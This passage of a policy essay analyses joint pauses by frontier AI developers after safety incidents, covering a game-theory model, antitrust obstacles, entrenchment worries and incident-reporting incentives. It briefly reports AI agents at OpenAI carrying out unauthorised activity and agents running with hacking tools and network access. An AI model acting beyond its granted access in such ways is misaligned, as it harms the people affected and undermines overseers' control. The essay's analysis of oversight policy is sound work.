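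The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, most importantly harm to everyone else. If an accident also cost outsiders 1,000, each 3-point cut in risk would be worth another 30 to them, and neither company would count it. Making companies pay for more of the damage would help. Once an accident costs a company more than 300, even a 3-point cut is worth more than 9 to it, so it will pause alone.

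The model also covers only a single decision. If the companies expect to face it again, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. In the 3-point case, a company that cheats gets 8 once and then nothing, while one that keeps cooperating gets 2 each round. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if each round has at least a 75% chance of being followed by another, since 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8. A company that believes the next AI model will win the market permanently has no such reason to cooperate.

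Real pauses also vary in length, and the first week of repairs probably prevents more accidents than the tenth. There are more than two developers, and one that stays out of an agreement can take business from all the others. Above all, nobody has measured *r*. A company frightened by an incident can overestimate it, believing that a pause would cut the risk by 10 points when the true figure is 3, and a company under competitive pressure can underestimate it.

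### When competitors agree to stop work

Agreeing to pause is risky under competition law, even when all the companies want to. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three developers agree to stop training for a month, their customers wait a month longer for better models. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

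Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement among AI developers to slow development invites the same objection, though a short halt to repair a particular fault would be easier to defend.

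The companies also lack official guidance. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down or stop. The two positions are closer than they sound, because companies can probably exchange warnings under existing law, but they face much greater legal risk if they agree on when each will train or release a model.

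Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes the same distinction about a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which critics of a waiver often cite. The statement reassures companies exchanging technical details of threats, but it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development. The table compares the main ways around this problem.

| Route | What it could cover | What it leaves unsolved |
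| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company decides alone | Any pause | Rivals may carry on |
| A Justice Department business review | A specific plan that companies submit in advance | Private lawsuits and other countries' laws |
| The Banks–Schiff proposal in Congress | Sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and theft by Chinese companies | Agreements to stop work |
| An exemption from Congress | An agreed pause, if the wording includes one | Strong political opposition |
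| A legal duty to pause | Every developer that the law covers | Developers abroad |

In a business review, companies describe a plan and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Developers should use this offer before the next incident, because they could not wait for an answer during one. They could submit a plan limited to short pauses in similar tests after a defined event, with an outside evaluator handling any commercially sensitive information.

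Hiring a common auditor, as in Alaga and Schuett's third version, would reduce the information that competitors exchange directly. The legal problem would remain, because a court may still find an agreement if each company promises the auditor to stop on the understanding that its rivals have promised the same.

In the autumn, Congress looked unlikely to grant AI companies an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the companies had sought a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies. An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies in other countries, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that they have nobody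 in Europe to ask for one.

A legal duty would avoid the antitrust problem most cleanly, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with one another. It would also solve the problem of getting every frontier developer to agree on how to slow down, which The Information raised in October in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. But Congress would have to pass the law first, and the people enforcing it could make mistakes too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against a bad regulator.

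### Would a joint pause protect the largest companies?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is the most prominent critic of an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, argues that a small group with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver.

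These objections are strong against letting the leading companies decide who may train a model and on what terms, but weaker against a short pause after an incident, because a smaller company outside the pause can catch up while the leaders are paused. In 2026 the companies that paused were among the leaders, and OpenAI said it lost ground by pausing.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning it announced its six-week delay. This gives the critics some support, since it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. However, Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

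A joint scheme could limit the danger by applying only to companies doing the risky activity, ending automatically after a fixed period, and letting an independent evaluator decide whether a company may resume. Competitors should have no vote on when another company restarts. Smaller developers should also be able to afford the safeguards, or the scheme would keep them out even after the pause ends.

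### Would the work move to less careful developers?

If OpenAI and Anthropic stop, the next important model may come from a less careful company. Amodei gives this as a reason not to halt AI development. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Those estimates help show how much a pause would reduce a lead. An 11-day pause uses up about 6% of a six-month lead and a six-week pause about 23%, if the other side doesn't pause and the delay isn't made up later. A developer could therefore pause for 11 days after a serious incident with little effect on the lead. Several six-week pauses would have a much larger effect, and Amodei called even one "very substantial".

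Google's autumn releases show that a rival will continue while others pause, but not that the rival is less careful. No public evidence establishes that dangerous work moved from one company to another in 2026. The pauses were short and often partial, so they probably would not have caused such a shift even if longer pauses would.

Work can also move within a company. If a developer stops its largest training run but continues smaller projects, its staff may keep making progress in places with weaker monitoring. A pause should therefore apply to the specific activity that has become dangerous, such as running agents with hacking tools and network access, in projects of any size.

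### Would companies stop reporting incidents?

An automatic joint pause could give a company another reason to keep quiet about an incident. Besides lawsuits and bad publicity, it would face the anger of every competitor it had stopped. A company that had fallen behind might instead be tempted to report a minor incident to hold up the leader.

Judging by the two-company model, the first problem depends on how serious the incident is. In the 3-point case, a company whose report makes both pause gains 2, so it would report unless reporting itself made it lose more than that. If a pause cut the probability by only 1 point, each company would lose 2 by stopping and would prefer not to report.

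In 2026, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents during a period in which it had twice paused its own work, so the prospect of stopping did not entirely prevent disclosure. But none of its reports obliged anyone else to stop, so this evidence does not show how companies would behave if a report required others to pause.

The trigger for a pause would have to be narrow. TechRadar counted roughly 30 cases between July and October, or about one every four days. If each had stopped the whole industry for two weeks, developers would hardly have worked at all, and they would soon have found reasons to classify fewer events as incidents.

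A better rule would separate reporting an incident from pausing. A company would report every qualifying incident, and its competitors would only have to check whether they had the same problem. An outside evaluator would recommend a pause if the incident was serious and the fault seemed likely to exist elsewhere. Reports would then rarely lead to a pause, and a company that was merely behind could not use one to stop its rivals. Embedded evaluators with enough access could also report incidents themselves, as Amodei proposes, which would make it harder for companies to stay silent.
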